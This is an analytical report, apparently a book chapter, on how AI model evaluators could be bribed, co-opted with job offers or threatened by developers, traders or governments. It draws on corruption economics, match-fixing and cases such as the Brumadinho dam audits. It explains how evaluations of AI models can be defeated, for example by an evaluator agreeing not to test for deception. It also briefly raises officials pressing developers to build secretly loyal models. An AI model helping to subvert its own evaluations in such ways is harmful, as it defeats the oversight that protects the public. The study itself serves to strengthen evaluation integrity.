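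A large company and a trader who has bet on the result could each bribe the same evaluator at the same price. The company would lose 500 if the bribe came out, so it needs to gain more than about 188 from the changed result for the bribe to be worth paying. The trader would lose only 0.2 and needs to gain just 3.2. The company therefore needs to gain almost sixty times as much as the trader.

The most likely briber is therefore someone with little to lose, who may come from outside the AI industry. Nearly all of the company's expected cost comes from the risk of being exposed, while nearly all of the trader's is the bribe itself. If the evaluator's price doubled, the company's threshold would rise only from 188 to 191, but the trader's would nearly double, to 6.2. A higher salary or a stronger conscience raises an evaluator's price, so it deters mainly small bribers. Deterring a large company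 requires a higher chance of detection or greater damage once it is caught.

| Chance of detection | Evaluator's lowest price | Company must gain more than | Trader must gain more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53 | 19 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 188 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 1.79 | 723 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 1,690 | 24 |

(Invented example, in millions of dollars.)

Raising the chance of detection from 1% to 10% multiplies the company's threshold by ten but less than doubles the trader's. With these numbers, the company would gain from bribing for the $76 million result only if the chance of detection were below about 4%.

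Nobody knows the real chance of being caught, and it can't be estimated from court records. Holden and Rodenberg counted 16 reported court decisions in the first fifty years of the US Sports Bribery Act, none of them about professional team sports. So few decisions could mean that sport is very clean or that detection is very poor.

The company's loss of $500 million is also a guess, and it is probably too low for the largest developers. It is 0.1% of the share value of a company worth $500 billion. If a bribery scandal reduced that value by 5%, the company would lose $25 billion, and at a 10% chance of detection it would need to gain about $9.3 billion for the bribe to pay. Even the $5 billion paper loss that shareholders avoided in the earlier example, where a finding was hidden before a share sale, would not be enough.

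A company also has lawful ways to improve a result. In Becker's model, an offender compares crime with the best alternative, so V should include only the gain beyond what the company could get legally. A developer that can test 27 private variants on Arena, or decline to provide a set of transcripts, may already have most of the benefit without a bribe. A trader usually has no lawful way to change a result.

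However, the person offering the bribe may put their own interests ahead of the company's. Suppose a manager will receive a $300,000 bonus if a model launches on time and would lose $500,000 if a bribe came to light. The manager cannot afford to pay an evaluator $830,000 out of that bonus. But if the manager can steer an $830,000 consulting contract to the evaluator, the company pays the bribe, and the manager needs to gain only about $185,000 for it to be worthwhile. The company would strongly object to risking $500 million for one bonus, but its size does not protect it from such a deal if it does not control what its managers can hand out.

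The formula gives the lowest bribe the evaluator would accept, and the actual price could be much higher. A trader with $10 million to gain could pay up to about $2.7 million and still expect a profit, so they would bargain over the difference. Real bribe prices rarely become public, but *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) describes an exception. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's secret-police chief under President Alberto Fujimori, kept signed contracts and videotapes of the people he bribed. Politicians received $3,000 to $50,000 a month and judges received roughly similar amounts, while one television station received as much as $1.5 million a month. Opposition politicians cost more than members of Fujimori's own party. The television station probably received more than the judges because a single hostile channel could reach the whole country, whereas each judge was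 one of many. An evaluator whose certificate alone decides a sale is more like the television station than a judge.

Requiring several evaluators to agree makes bribery harder because the briber has to pay more people and each deal adds a chance of exposure. Suppose the briber must buy three evaluators to get the same 30-point change, each deal has a 10% chance of detection, and exposing one deal exposes them all. The overall chance of detection rises to 27%, and each evaluator now wants about $1.6 million because a colleague's mistake could ruin them too. The trader's threshold rises sevenfold, from $3.2 million to about $22 million, and the company's rises from $188 million to about $640 million. This protection depends on the evaluators being truly separate. If all three rely on one set of files from the developer, someone who alters those files doesn't need to bribe any of them.

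### Pay and bonds

An employer can raise an evaluator's price by making the job worth keeping. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to do this for people who enforce the law. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a compact version of their argument. An honest official earns a wage w. A corrupt one who escapes detection earns w plus the bribe b, and one who is found out loses the job and earns v elsewhere. The official has no reason to take the bribe if the job pays at least this much more than the alternative:

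w − v = b(1 − p) / p

An official who faces a 50% chance of detection will resist a $1 million bribe only if the job is worth $1 million more than the next best one over all remaining years. At a 10% chance, the job must be worth $9 million more, so higher pay is an expensive substitute for detection. These figures come from rearranging the evaluator's formula, assuming the official has no moral objection to the bribe and that lost earnings are the only penalty.

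Such high pay would make officials rich at public expense. Becker and Stigler proposed that officials buy the job by posting a bond equal to the total premium it pays over other work. They earn the bond back through the high wage and lose whatever remains if found corrupt, so over a career they earn no more than in other work. In theory, the employer could then set a very large bond and rarely check anyone, since checking costs money and threatening to keep the bond costs almost nothing. But Olken points out that an employer holding large bonds has a reason to dismiss people without cause and keep the money.

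Becker's original model similarly implies that the cheapest deterrent is a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* treats employee theft as a natural test of whether employers behave this way. The approach fails for AI evaluators because few could pay a large enough penalty. If detection fell from 10% to 1% in the invented example, the evaluator's total penalty would have to rise from $2.5 million to $32.5 million to keep the lowest price at $830,000. Raising a fine beyond what someone can pay adds no deterrence. Prison can add to the threat, but only up to a point. Becker values a sentence by the earnings and freedom the prisoner gives up, so it is a heavier penalty for well-paid specialists.

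Pay may also be a weaker deterrent in AI evaluation. The wage premium compares the job with the next best one, which for many evaluators would be at a leading developer that may well pay more than a charity or a government institute. Losing the evaluation job would then not hurt them financially, unless the scandal also put off other employers. An evaluator mostly risks their reputation, which matters less if the company that paid the bribe is also willing to hire them afterwards.

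Even corrupt officials may have a reason to protect their jobs. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Corruption Dynamics*, examined a public works programme in India in which officials put invented workers on the payroll. According to Olken's summary, when one kind of project became more profitable to steal from, officials stole less from another kind. They apparently did not want to lose a job that had become more lucrative. If evaluators behave similarly, years of honest work on minor tests do not prove that someone will stay honest when a very large sum depends on the result.

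### Collusion and the job offer

The bribes discussed so far are single payments. In practice, an evaluator and a developer may deal with each other for years, and much of what they exchange is not money. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses such relationships with three parties: a principal who needs information, a supervisor who gathers it and an agent whom the supervisor watches. In AI evaluation, the principal is the public, a buyer or a government, the supervisor is the evaluator and the agent is the developer.

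In Tirole's example, a factory worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. If the owner can observe every payment, they can solve this cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and basing the worker's pay on the report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two gain by reporting fewer faults and sharing the worker's extra pay, whatever contract the owner writes. In this extreme case the report is worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

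The engineer becomes useful again if the owner can later observe evidence of the true quality. Arena's later vote on the downloadable Llama 4 model was such a check, but tests of internal-only models have none.

The type of evidence also matters. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) found in a similar three-party model that possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, roughly meaning evidence that others can verify. A log of test answers that a second team can reproduce is fairly hard, but a judgment that a company's safeguards are "adequate" is soft, and an evaluator can slant it without inventing anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguished deals to misreport what the supervisor found from deals in which the supervisor is paid beforehand to stop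 looking. In the second kind, the evaluator may not need to write anything false. For example, an evaluator who agrees not to test for deception can truthfully write that the tests found none.

Tirole expected most hidden payments to be non-monetary, since a cash payment can serve as evidence. His examples include defence contractors who hire the civil servants they have dealt with. Such a job offer is hard to prove as a bribe because the contractor can always cite the official's "great talent", and the explanation may be true. A secret $830,000 transfer from a developer to an evaluator would give an investigator most of the evidence needed to prove bribery. The developer hiring the evaluator six months after a favourable report would be much weaker evidence, because such hires often happen for good reasons.

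In the invented example, if paying with a job instead of cash cut the chance of detection from 10% to 1%, the company's threshold would fall from $188 million to $19 million. The job also costs the company less than it is worth to the evaluator, because the company gets useful work in return. The evaluator's moral reluctance is probably lower too, since someone who would never accept cash may easily come to feel more sympathetic towards a future employer.

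When the bribe is a job, neither side can enforce the bargain. Once the report is out, the developer can go back on the offer, and the evaluator can't sue. Tirole argued that repeated dealings solve this problem, since each side keeps its word in order to benefit next time. The developer is also well placed to notice if the evaluator breaks the bargain because, unlike the public, it can compare the report with what the evaluator saw.

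Tirole therefore thought that organisations might prefer short relationships, and gave consulting firms, mobile civil servants and anonymous journal referees as examples. But evaluators learn less in a short relationship. Tirole conceded that consultants often have limited access to information, and an embedded evaluator who leaves after six weeks will have the same problem.

Italian football offers some evidence that career rewards can corrupt. *Match Rigging and the Career Concerns of Referees* (Boeri and Severgnini, 2011) used the records of Calciopoli, a 2006 judicial inquiry into corruption in the Italian league. Referees involved in rigging were promoted to top matches, which matter to a referee's career, and their official evaluations did not suffer. In *Changing the way that referees are paid would be an important step* (2013), the same economists suggested a flat rate of pay, similar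 to the fixed wage in Tirole's factory, which would remove some of the reward for pleasing whoever assigns the matches. An equivalent for AI evaluators would have to cover the jobs they take later as well as their salaries.

### Do people behave as the model predicts?

The best evidence on officials' pay comes from public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city began a crackdown on corrupt purchasing in 1996. As Olken recounts, Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, then rose to about 10% below their original level as monitoring eased. Better-paid purchasing officers obtained lower prices only in the later period, by about 2.5% for every 10% that their pay exceeded what they could earn elsewhere.

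This fits the wage formula well. Pay makes a difference when monitoring is moderate, but good pay does not deter an official who runs no risk of losing the job, and intense monitoring deters even a badly paid one. The estimate is based on 544 purchases and is barely statistically significant, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the result suggests that paying evaluators more would achieve little while nobody investigates them.

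Becker noted a common view among judges that the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the sentence. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually supported this view. A 10% rise in either should have the same effect on a risk-neutral offender, so Becker concluded that offenders must enjoy risk. A simpler explanation may be enough for evaluators. A higher chance of detection makes every loss more likely, including the loss of a career, whereas a higher fine raises only the fine. In the invented example, doubling the chance of detection raises the evaluator's lowest price by 50%, from $830,000 to $1.25 million, while doubling the fine raises it by 7%.

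An experiment on match-fixing supports the emphasis on detection. Giel, Dallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption and Self-Sabotage in Sporting Competitions*, had people compete in pairs at a task that took real effort and offered them a bribe to perform badly. A higher chance of detection deterred people more than a higher fine did. Weaker performers were more likely to accept the bribe, perhaps because they expected to lose anyway and so gave up less by sabotaging themselves. Laboratory fines are small and nobody's career is at stake, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

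Whether bribery pays depends on the chance of punishment, which can be far lower than the chance of inspection. NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Corruption* describes an experiment in which Olken tested this in more than 600 Indonesian villages, each of which was building a small road. In some villages, officials learned before construction began that the government would certainly audit the project. In the others, the chance of an audit was about 4%. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the roads had likely cost, and compared that with what the villages said they had spent. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending on the roads from about 28% to 19%.

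A fall of almost a third is a large effect for one change in policy, but a fifth of the money still disappeared under an audit that everyone knew was coming. The auditors do not seem to have been wholly corrupt, since their scores partly agreed with those of the independent engineers. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and irregular tenders, which rarely prove a crime. Similarly, a second reviewer might see from an AI evaluator's notes that someone softened a conclusion between drafts, but have no way to show why.

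Village officials also adapted. Auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who worked on it. When an audit was certain, relatives of the project's head became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work, relative to other villagers. Olken and Pande found the same pattern in their wider review, where corrupt officials responded to monitoring and punishment but then looked for another way to profit. If AI evaluators have to declare cash and gifts, a developer intent on bribing them will probably offer jobs and research grants instead.

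Detection also depends on how many other people are corrupt. Olken's lecture gives a simple case in which the chance of detection equals the share of honest colleagues. If the job is worth exactly one bribe more than the alternative, taking a bribe pays only when more than half of colleagues are corrupt. A short crackdown can then have a lasting effect if it brings the corrupt share below half. AI evaluation probably starts with most people honest. But the result assumes that honest colleagues notice and report bribery, which is doubtful when one person works alone under a confidentiality agreement.

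People do not take every bribe that would pay. Most participants in the experiment by Giel and colleagues did not choose the option that would have earned them the most money, but some of them accepted bad bargains rather than refusing good ones, so the result does not cleanly measure honesty. Officials in the Indonesian villages also seem to have held back. They faced only a 4% chance of an audit, yet they spent more than 70% of the money on the road. Some of that restraint was surely prudence, since the neighbours would have noticed a missing road, but fear of auditors can't explain much of it. A model that left out moral reluctance would predict far more theft.

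However, a briber needs only one willing evaluator. If any one of ten staff could alter a result, and each had a 5% chance of being willing, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them was. The briber would still have to find that person, and would risk exposure by approaching the wrong one. If half of the people approached would refuse, and one in five of those would report the offer, a single approach would carry a 10% risk of exposure before any money changed hands. That risk would cost the company in the example an expected $50 million and the trader $20,000. Holden and Rodenberg propose giving immunity to the first participant who reports a fix, which would add to the risk because neither side could trust the other to keep quiet.

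## When do threats take the place of bribes?

Threats tend to replace bribes where one company, employer or government controls something the evaluator cannot do without, and can withdraw it for a reason that looks ordinary. An evaluator can usually turn down a bribe and carry on as before, but refusing to give in to a threat could leave them worse off.

### How a threat lowers the price

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models an interest group that can offer an official money, threaten harm, or do both. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges. The model also covers lesser harms, such as lawsuits and smear campaigns.

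The official earns a wage w. Accepting a bribe b leaves the official with w + b − c, where c is the cost of getting involved, including guilt and the risk of being caught. Refusing leaves w − h, where h is the harm the group inflicts. The official therefore accepts when

b ≥ c − h

Each dollar of harm that a group can credibly threaten reduces the bribe it must pay by a dollar. Making the threat also costs the group little, because it pays for a punishment only when somebody refuses. If punishing an official costs $1 million and nine in ten give in, the threat costs an average of $100,000 per official. In June 2002, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, it had killed two mayors, and 222 had resigned.

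Groups that can make threats need fewer resources to gain influence, so groups with less to gain also find it worth trying. Corruption becomes more common while each bribe gets smaller, so small bribes don't show that corruption is rare. In the model, any group that seeks influence uses both bribes and threats, but this follows from an assumption that the first small bribe and the first small threat take almost no resources. A client who can drop an evaluator with one email may not need to offer money.

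A threat made only once may be a bluff, because punishing an official who has already refused hurts the group too and doesn't undo the refusal. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, showed that a group that deals with several officials in turn can punish one refusal to make later officials believe the threat. This works even if the officials initially see only a small chance that the group is the kind that always retaliates. In their worked example, each official loses 3 by giving in, and a punishment takes 1.3 from the official and 1 from the group. With ten officials, the group pays the early ones 1.7 instead of 3. The bribe rises again towards the end, when few officials are left to frighten.

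Threats can also work on officials who aren't corruptible. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) left bribes out of their model and found that honest and able leaders would still adopt some bad policies under pressure.

Threats also affect who wants the job. A group that offers the smallest bribe that will work leaves the official with w − h whether or not they accept it, so even those who take the money are worse off than if nobody had approached them. If a job pays $300,000 and comes with expected harm worth $80,000, people who can earn more than $220,000 elsewhere will stay away. When Argentina's economy collapsed in 2002, banks found it easy to sue the officials who regulated them. The central bank's president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity, partly because he could not attract good directors, and resigned when Congress refused. The model probably overstates this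 effect for AI evaluators, many of whom already accept less than a developer would pay because they think the work matters. But they may care just as much as anyone else about a lawsuit that could bankrupt them.

Higher pay for politicians is only a partial remedy. Dal Bó and Di Tella recommended making office more rewarding, but Pulejo and Querubín found in *Plata y Plomo* (2023) that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public purchasing and also suffered more criminal violence. Criminals apparently turned to force once bribes no longer worked on these politicians.

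For an AI evaluator, the harm H from refusing comes straight off the earlier formula for the lowest acceptable bribe:

B* = [p(F + L) + m − H] / (1 − p)

In the earlier invented example, with a 10% chance of detection, the evaluator wanted a bribe of at least $830,000. Suppose refusing now brings a 50% chance of losing a contract worth $1 million more than the next best work. The expected loss from refusing, H, is then $500,000, and the minimum bribe falls to about $280,000. If H reaches $750,000, the evaluator gives in without a bribe, and above that would even pay to be left alone.

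As before, a change in the evaluator's price matters mainly to the trader. The trader's threshold falls from $3.2 million to $1.1 million, while the company's barely moves, from $188 million to $186 million. Companies have another reason to use threats, since many are lawful or at least deniable. If a company threatens not to renew a contract, exposure would cost it $20 million instead of $500 million, and the evaluator asks for no money, then the company needs to gain only $7.4 million plus the cost of punishing evaluators who refuse.

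### Vale and the auditors of the Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a mining waste dam owned by Vale, a large iron ore producer, collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 272 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection group, had declared the dam stable. The rules required an outside auditor to sign the declaration, but Vale chose and paid the auditor.

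Much of the dispute concerns the dam's safety factor, the ratio of the forces holding it in place to the forces pushing it towards collapse. In theory, a dam fails below 1. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for conditions in which water cannot drain from the waste quickly enough. The *Relatório Final* of the Controladoria-Geral da União, Brazil's federal comptroller, gives recommended minimums of 1.1 to 1.6, depending on the circumstances. Vale's own target was 1.3. The report concludes that TÜV SÜD knew it should have refused to certify the dam and that it issued two fraudulent declarations, in June and September 2018.

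Vale had replaced the auditor Tractebel with TÜV SÜD before the June declaration. According to BBC's *Brazil dam*, two firms had refused to sign and lost the work. Prosecutors described a system of "retaliation and reward" in which Vale shut out auditors who objected and gave contracts to those who went along (Rodrigues, 2020, *Vale–Tüv Süd collusion said to have caused tragedy in Brumadinho*). Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, said in a deposition that he had felt "pressured" by Vale employees, according to Reuters. Prosecutors allege that Vale's executives told Namba to sign or risk losing the contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

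Vale said it was perplexed by the accusations of fraud. TÜV SÜD told the comptroller that companies routinely change auditors, that it had earned only normal fees, and that no rule required a factor of 1.3. It also pointed out that its safety factor was lower than its predecessors'. That counts against the idea that Vale hired it for flattering calculations, but the accusation is that TÜV SÜD signed despite the low factor. According to the BBC, TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale in March 2019 that its experts could not confirm the stability of nine dams, and that earlier calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters".

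Without a declaration, the mine would have had to stop work. According to Por Dentro de Minas, a judge found signs that TÜV SÜD employees had hidden the dam's condition to keep Vale's contracts. If that is right, the possible loss of future fees influenced them more than the far larger damages their employer could face if the dam failed. A lost contract would have hurt within months, while the court cases are still going on almost eight years later.

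The criminal trial in Brazil opened on February 23, 2026, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supports the victims' families. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that the Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, on April 7, bringing the number of accused to 16. It also reported that hearings run until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. No court has convicted anyone so far.

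In Munich, about 1,500 claimants are seeking more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD, which maintains that the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. According to Knauth's *Unfall* (2026), the first engineer to testify told the court on December 2 that colleagues saw a German engineer as a kind of superior. This testimony bears on whether the German parent shares responsibility. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German manager since 2019 but have not decided whether to bring charges, and ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* warns that they have only until January 2029 to do so.

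### Employers that judge their own work

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking compared how easy 190 countries made it to run a company. The governments that advertised a good position to investors also owned the Bank. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition, raising the country from 85th to 78th place. The Bank was then seeking more capital from its member governments and wanted China's support. According to WilmerHale, the pressure on staff came from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. The firm also found improper changes that favoured Saudi Arabia in the 2020 edition. Some staff told the firm they had gone along because they feared retaliation from a manager.

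Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her and said she had only asked staff to check the data. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the 2018 edition, said she had not pressured him. In October 2021, after the Bank had abolished the ranking, the Fund's board found that the evidence did not conclusively show that Georgieva had played an improper role, and kept her in office.

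Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret a senior official's conversations with staff whose careers depended on senior officials. A request to check China's data again is harmless if staff feel free to answer that the data are correct, but otherwise it works as a threat, perhaps without the official intending one.

Boeing's certifying staff were in a similar position. The US aviation regulator lets some of the company's employees approve parts of its aircraft on the regulator's behalf, while Boeing continues to pay and promote them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, published by a committee of the House of Representatives in 2020, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not count unsafe approvals, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. But if more than a quarter fear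 the consequences of reporting, a lack of formal complaints is weak evidence that pressure is absent. Boeing later changed who managed these employees. In 2024 an expert panel appointed by the regulator found that this change had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

### The Moscow laboratory

Grigory Rodchenkov ran the Moscow laboratory that tested Russian athletes for banned drugs. In 2011 Russian police investigated him and his sister for dealing in steroids. A court convicted his sister, but the case against Rodchenkov ended without a conviction and he kept his post. By Rodchenkov's account, the state protected him because it needed him, which also meant it could stop protecting him.

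In 2016 Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor investigating for the World Anti-Doping Agency, reported that the Moscow anti-doping laboratory had passed positive results to Russia's sports ministry before recording them. A deputy minister then decided which athletes to protect, and the laboratory reported their samples as clean. More than 300 positive results disappeared this way. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officers of the security service, the FSB, helped swap athletes' urine for clean samples through a hole in the wall of the laboratory there. An earlier commission had reported that FSB officers regularly visited the Moscow laboratory and that staff believed their offices were bugged.

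Rodchenkov mixed a steroid cocktail for athletes himself and received a state honour after the Sochi Games, so he may have needed little coercion. But his staff would have had to defy the security service to report an honest result.

He fled to the United States in November 2015 and told his story to *The New York Times* the following year. The World Anti-Doping Agency withdrew the laboratory's accreditation, and Russia could not compete under its own flag at several Olympic Games. The Russian government denies that it ran a doping programme. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes because the evidence against each of them was insufficient. The ruling does not refute McLaren's account of the laboratory, but it limits what that account proves about any one athlete.

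Vale's auditors could have kept their independence by giving up a client, and a World Bank economist could have done so by changing jobs, but Rodchenkov had to leave the country. In each case, one party could punish the evaluator for refusing, and the evaluator had no one comparably powerful to turn to. An auditor with fifty clients of similar size can afford to lose one by refusing to sign, unless the others also prefer auditors who sign.

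### Levers over AI evaluators

| Lever | Who holds it | What the evaluator could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers | The next model, and the material needed to assess it |
| Contracts | Clients, including developers | Income and future work |
| Secrecy agreements | Developers and former employers | The freedom to explain a finding, and sometimes money |
| Lawsuits | Developers and anyone who dislikes a result | Legal fees and months of staff time, even after a win |
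| Visas | Governments, and employers that sponsor staff | The right to live and work in the country |
| Public funding | Governments | Budgets and jobs |
| Political attack | Officials, politicians and influential critics | Reputation and future appointments |

Withdrawing evaluators' access is probably the strongest threat developers can make. It is legal, developers lose almost nothing by doing it, and they can always cite security. The threat also fits the reputation model, since a few large developers deal with many small evaluators who all know one another. A developer that ended one pilot after a harsh report might never need to end another. Several evaluators already work for rival developers at the same time, so losing access to one developer would hurt them less.

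Secrecy agreements can work without anyone enforcing them. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested shares of departing employees who would not promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never done so, and dropped the terms after Vox reported them. An employee with most of their savings in those shares had a strong reason to stay quiet. This matters for evaluations because former developer staff often become evaluators.

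The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies harmful content on social media, has faced two of these kinds of pressure. X, formerly Twitter, sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor, including the group's British head, Imran Ahmed. Ahmed lived legally in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The group campaigns as well as doing research, so it was a more obvious political target than a technical laboratory would be. But AI evaluators also employ many foreigners, and when a visa depends on one employer, that employer can threaten a worker's right to stay in the country as well as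 their salary.

Governments can also apply pressure through developers. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, note that the US executive branch controls Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million for each of four developers, export licences for chips, and antitrust cases. They worry that officials could use this power to make developers build models secretly loyal to the officials. The same power could make a developer drop an evaluator that had embarrassed the government, and the evaluator might never learn why it lost access.

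Companies learn to anticipate what officials want, so nobody has to make a demand. When somebody does, it is hard to prove. A federal appeals court ruled that the Biden administration had unconstitutionally coerced social media companies, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether coercion had taken place.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, because the agencies that now test models for the government would have to check them for loyalty to the agencies' own superiors. This would free the evaluator from the president's control but not from political pressure, since Congress can also cut its budget. An evaluator with several sources of money would be harder to threaten than one that depended on Congress alone.

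### When the evaluator makes the threat

An evaluator whose verdict can ruin someone can demand payment for an honest verdict. In the reputation model, when the threatened harm exceeds the loss from giving in, the bribe turns negative, meaning that the target pays the person making the threat. Dal Bó and colleagues apply this to a corrupt judge who gives unfairly harsh sentences to defendants who do not pay, so that later defendants will. Their example is Thomas Maloney, a Chicago judge who took bribes to fix cases. Judge Richard Posner doubted that Maloney had treated defendants who did not bribe him any worse. The model shows only that a corrupt judge has a reason to do so, but Dal Bó and colleagues argue that courts should review all of such a judge's past cases.

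Anti-doping officials did something similar to athletes. The Russian marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova paid about €450,000 to hide suspicious blood results, and got €300,000 back when she was banned anyway. In 2020 a French court convicted Lamine Diack, the former president of world athletics, of corruption in a scheme that delayed cases against Russian athletes in return for money. Shobukhova's results really were suspicious, so she was partly paying for ordinary concealment. An athlete with clean blood would have had less reason to pay, as long as another laboratory could test the sample.

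No case of extortion by an AI evaluator has come to light. An evaluator with more power to stop a release has more opportunity for it. In the earlier example, replacing a bad cybersecurity result with a clean one was worth $76 million to a developer, so a dishonest tester who threatened to invent a bad result could in theory demand almost that much. If a second evaluator could overturn nine in ten false results before they did any damage, the threat would be worth only about $7.6 million. A verdict based on judgment, or on classified tests that outsiders cannot repeat, would be much harder to overturn.

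An evaluator may demand something other than cash. A leaderboard's operator could favour developers that buy its private analysis, or a government could approve a model in exchange for a concession on something else. Developers would find either hard to report because the same evaluator would judge their next model. An honest evaluator that sells advice could also be falsely accused of extortion whenever it criticises a company that turned the advice down.

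## What does match-fixing show about when corruption begins?

Match-fixing tends to begin when a result becomes valuable to somebody and the people who can change it lose little by doing so. Sport is useful for studying this because it produces thousands of similar contests with recorded scores, so researchers can compare those in which somebody had a reason to cheat with those in which nobody did. AI evaluation has too few public cases for this comparison.

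### Buyers and sellers of fixes

*Match-Fixing* (Forrest, 2024) distinguishes three motives. A team may want a sporting result, such as a title. A competition organiser may want events on the field to serve its own interests, such as a longer series that sells more tickets. Or somebody may want to win bets. An AI developer that corrupts an evaluation resembles the team, because it wants the result itself. The trader in the earlier bribery example resembles the gambler, who doesn't care which side wins as long as they know in advance.

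In May 1993, days before playing in the European Cup final, the French football club Marseille paid players from Valenciennes, a much weaker club, to go easy in a league match. Marseille would probably have won anyway. One Valenciennes player, Jacques Glassmann, refused the money and reported the offer. The authorities took away Marseille's French title and later relegated the club, and its president, Bernard Tapie, went to prison. In theory, a large organisation should take such a risk only for a large gain, but Marseille took it for a slightly better chance of winning one match. Its managers presumably thought that nobody would talk.

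Forrest analyses betting-related match-fixing in terms of supply and demand. Criminals who want to bet on a result they have bought create the demand, and players and officials supply the fixes. Demand depends on the depth of the betting market, meaning how much someone can stake without moving the odds or attracting attention.

Bag and Saha (2016), in *Match-Fixing in a Monopoly Betting Market*, give a formula for the fixer's expected profit:

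(1 − λp)(z / π − b − αg) − z

In this model, a bribe cuts a team's probability of winning from p to λp. The fixer bets z on the other team, at a price of π for each dollar the bet pays out. The bribe is b, and the fixer pays it only if the fix works. The fixer's chance of conviction times the fine is αg.

Suppose the bribe and the expected fine add up to $20,000, the bribed team still has a 10% chance of winning, and the odds are even, so π is 50 cents. A fixer who stakes $10,000 loses $10,000 on average. With a $22,500 stake the fixer breaks even on average, and with $100,000 the expected profit is $62,000. A bookmaker would notice a $100,000 bet on an obscure match, but in a deep market it can go unnoticed among the other bets.

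This is why fixing can grow without players becoming any less honest. In *Match fixing*, an article for his university, Forrest links the growth to online technology, which joined national betting markets into a global one. Football, cricket and tennis have suffered most because they attract the most betting. Fixers also tend to bet on the result or the number of goals rather than on, say, red cards, which are easier to arrange but attract few bets.

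Players will fix a match for less money when they have little to lose. The obvious cases are players with low or unpaid wages and those close to retirement, who have few future earnings at risk. Debt has a similar effect. Jontay Porter, a basketball player for the Toronto Raptors, admitted in 2024 that he had left two games early so that gamblers could win bets on his poor statistics, as a way to clear his own gambling debts. Players also take less when the match decides nothing. In January 2000, when South Africa had already won its cricket series against England, its captain, Hansie Cronje, took money and a leather jacket from a bookmaker who wanted a result other than a draw in a rain-hit match.

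Forrest (2012), in *The Threat to Football from Betting-Related Corruption*, found the highest risk in Europe's lower divisions, where players earn modest pay but betting is heavy, mostly through Asian markets. Finnish football, for example, attracts unusual amounts of foreign betting money in summer because most other European leagues are on holiday, but its players earn no more as a result.

A bookmaker can profit from a fixed match. In Bag and Saha's model, a bookmaker without competitors earns least from an even match, about 17 cents per dollar that ordinary customers bet. If one team has only a one-in-eight chance of winning, the bookmaker earns 42 cents, because many customers still back the likely loser. A bookmaker who suspects that a fixer can bribe one team may therefore set odds that invite the fix, lose money to the fixer and recover more from everyone else. This works only if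 the other customers don't suspect a fix. It also works less often when the fixer might bribe either team, since the bookmaker then can't tell which team to steer customers toward.

### Tennis players who could not live on prize money

Tennis is the best example of a betting market opening up around people who were already badly paid. *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis* (Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin, 2018) counted about 14,000 nominal professionals, of whom only the top 250 to 350 earned enough to cover their costs. In 2014 those costs averaged about $39,000 a year for men and $40,000 for women, without a coach. Winning a lowest-tier tournament rarely paid more than $4,000, so a player would have had to win about ten a year to break even.

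In 2012 the International Tennis Federation began selling live scores from this tier to the data company Sportradar, which allowed bookmakers to take bets during play. Gamblers could bet on 40,000 of these matches in 2013 and more than 60,000 in 2016. Over the same period, alerts about suspicious matches on the tier rose from 15 a year to 240, or from about one alert per 2,700 matches to one per 250.

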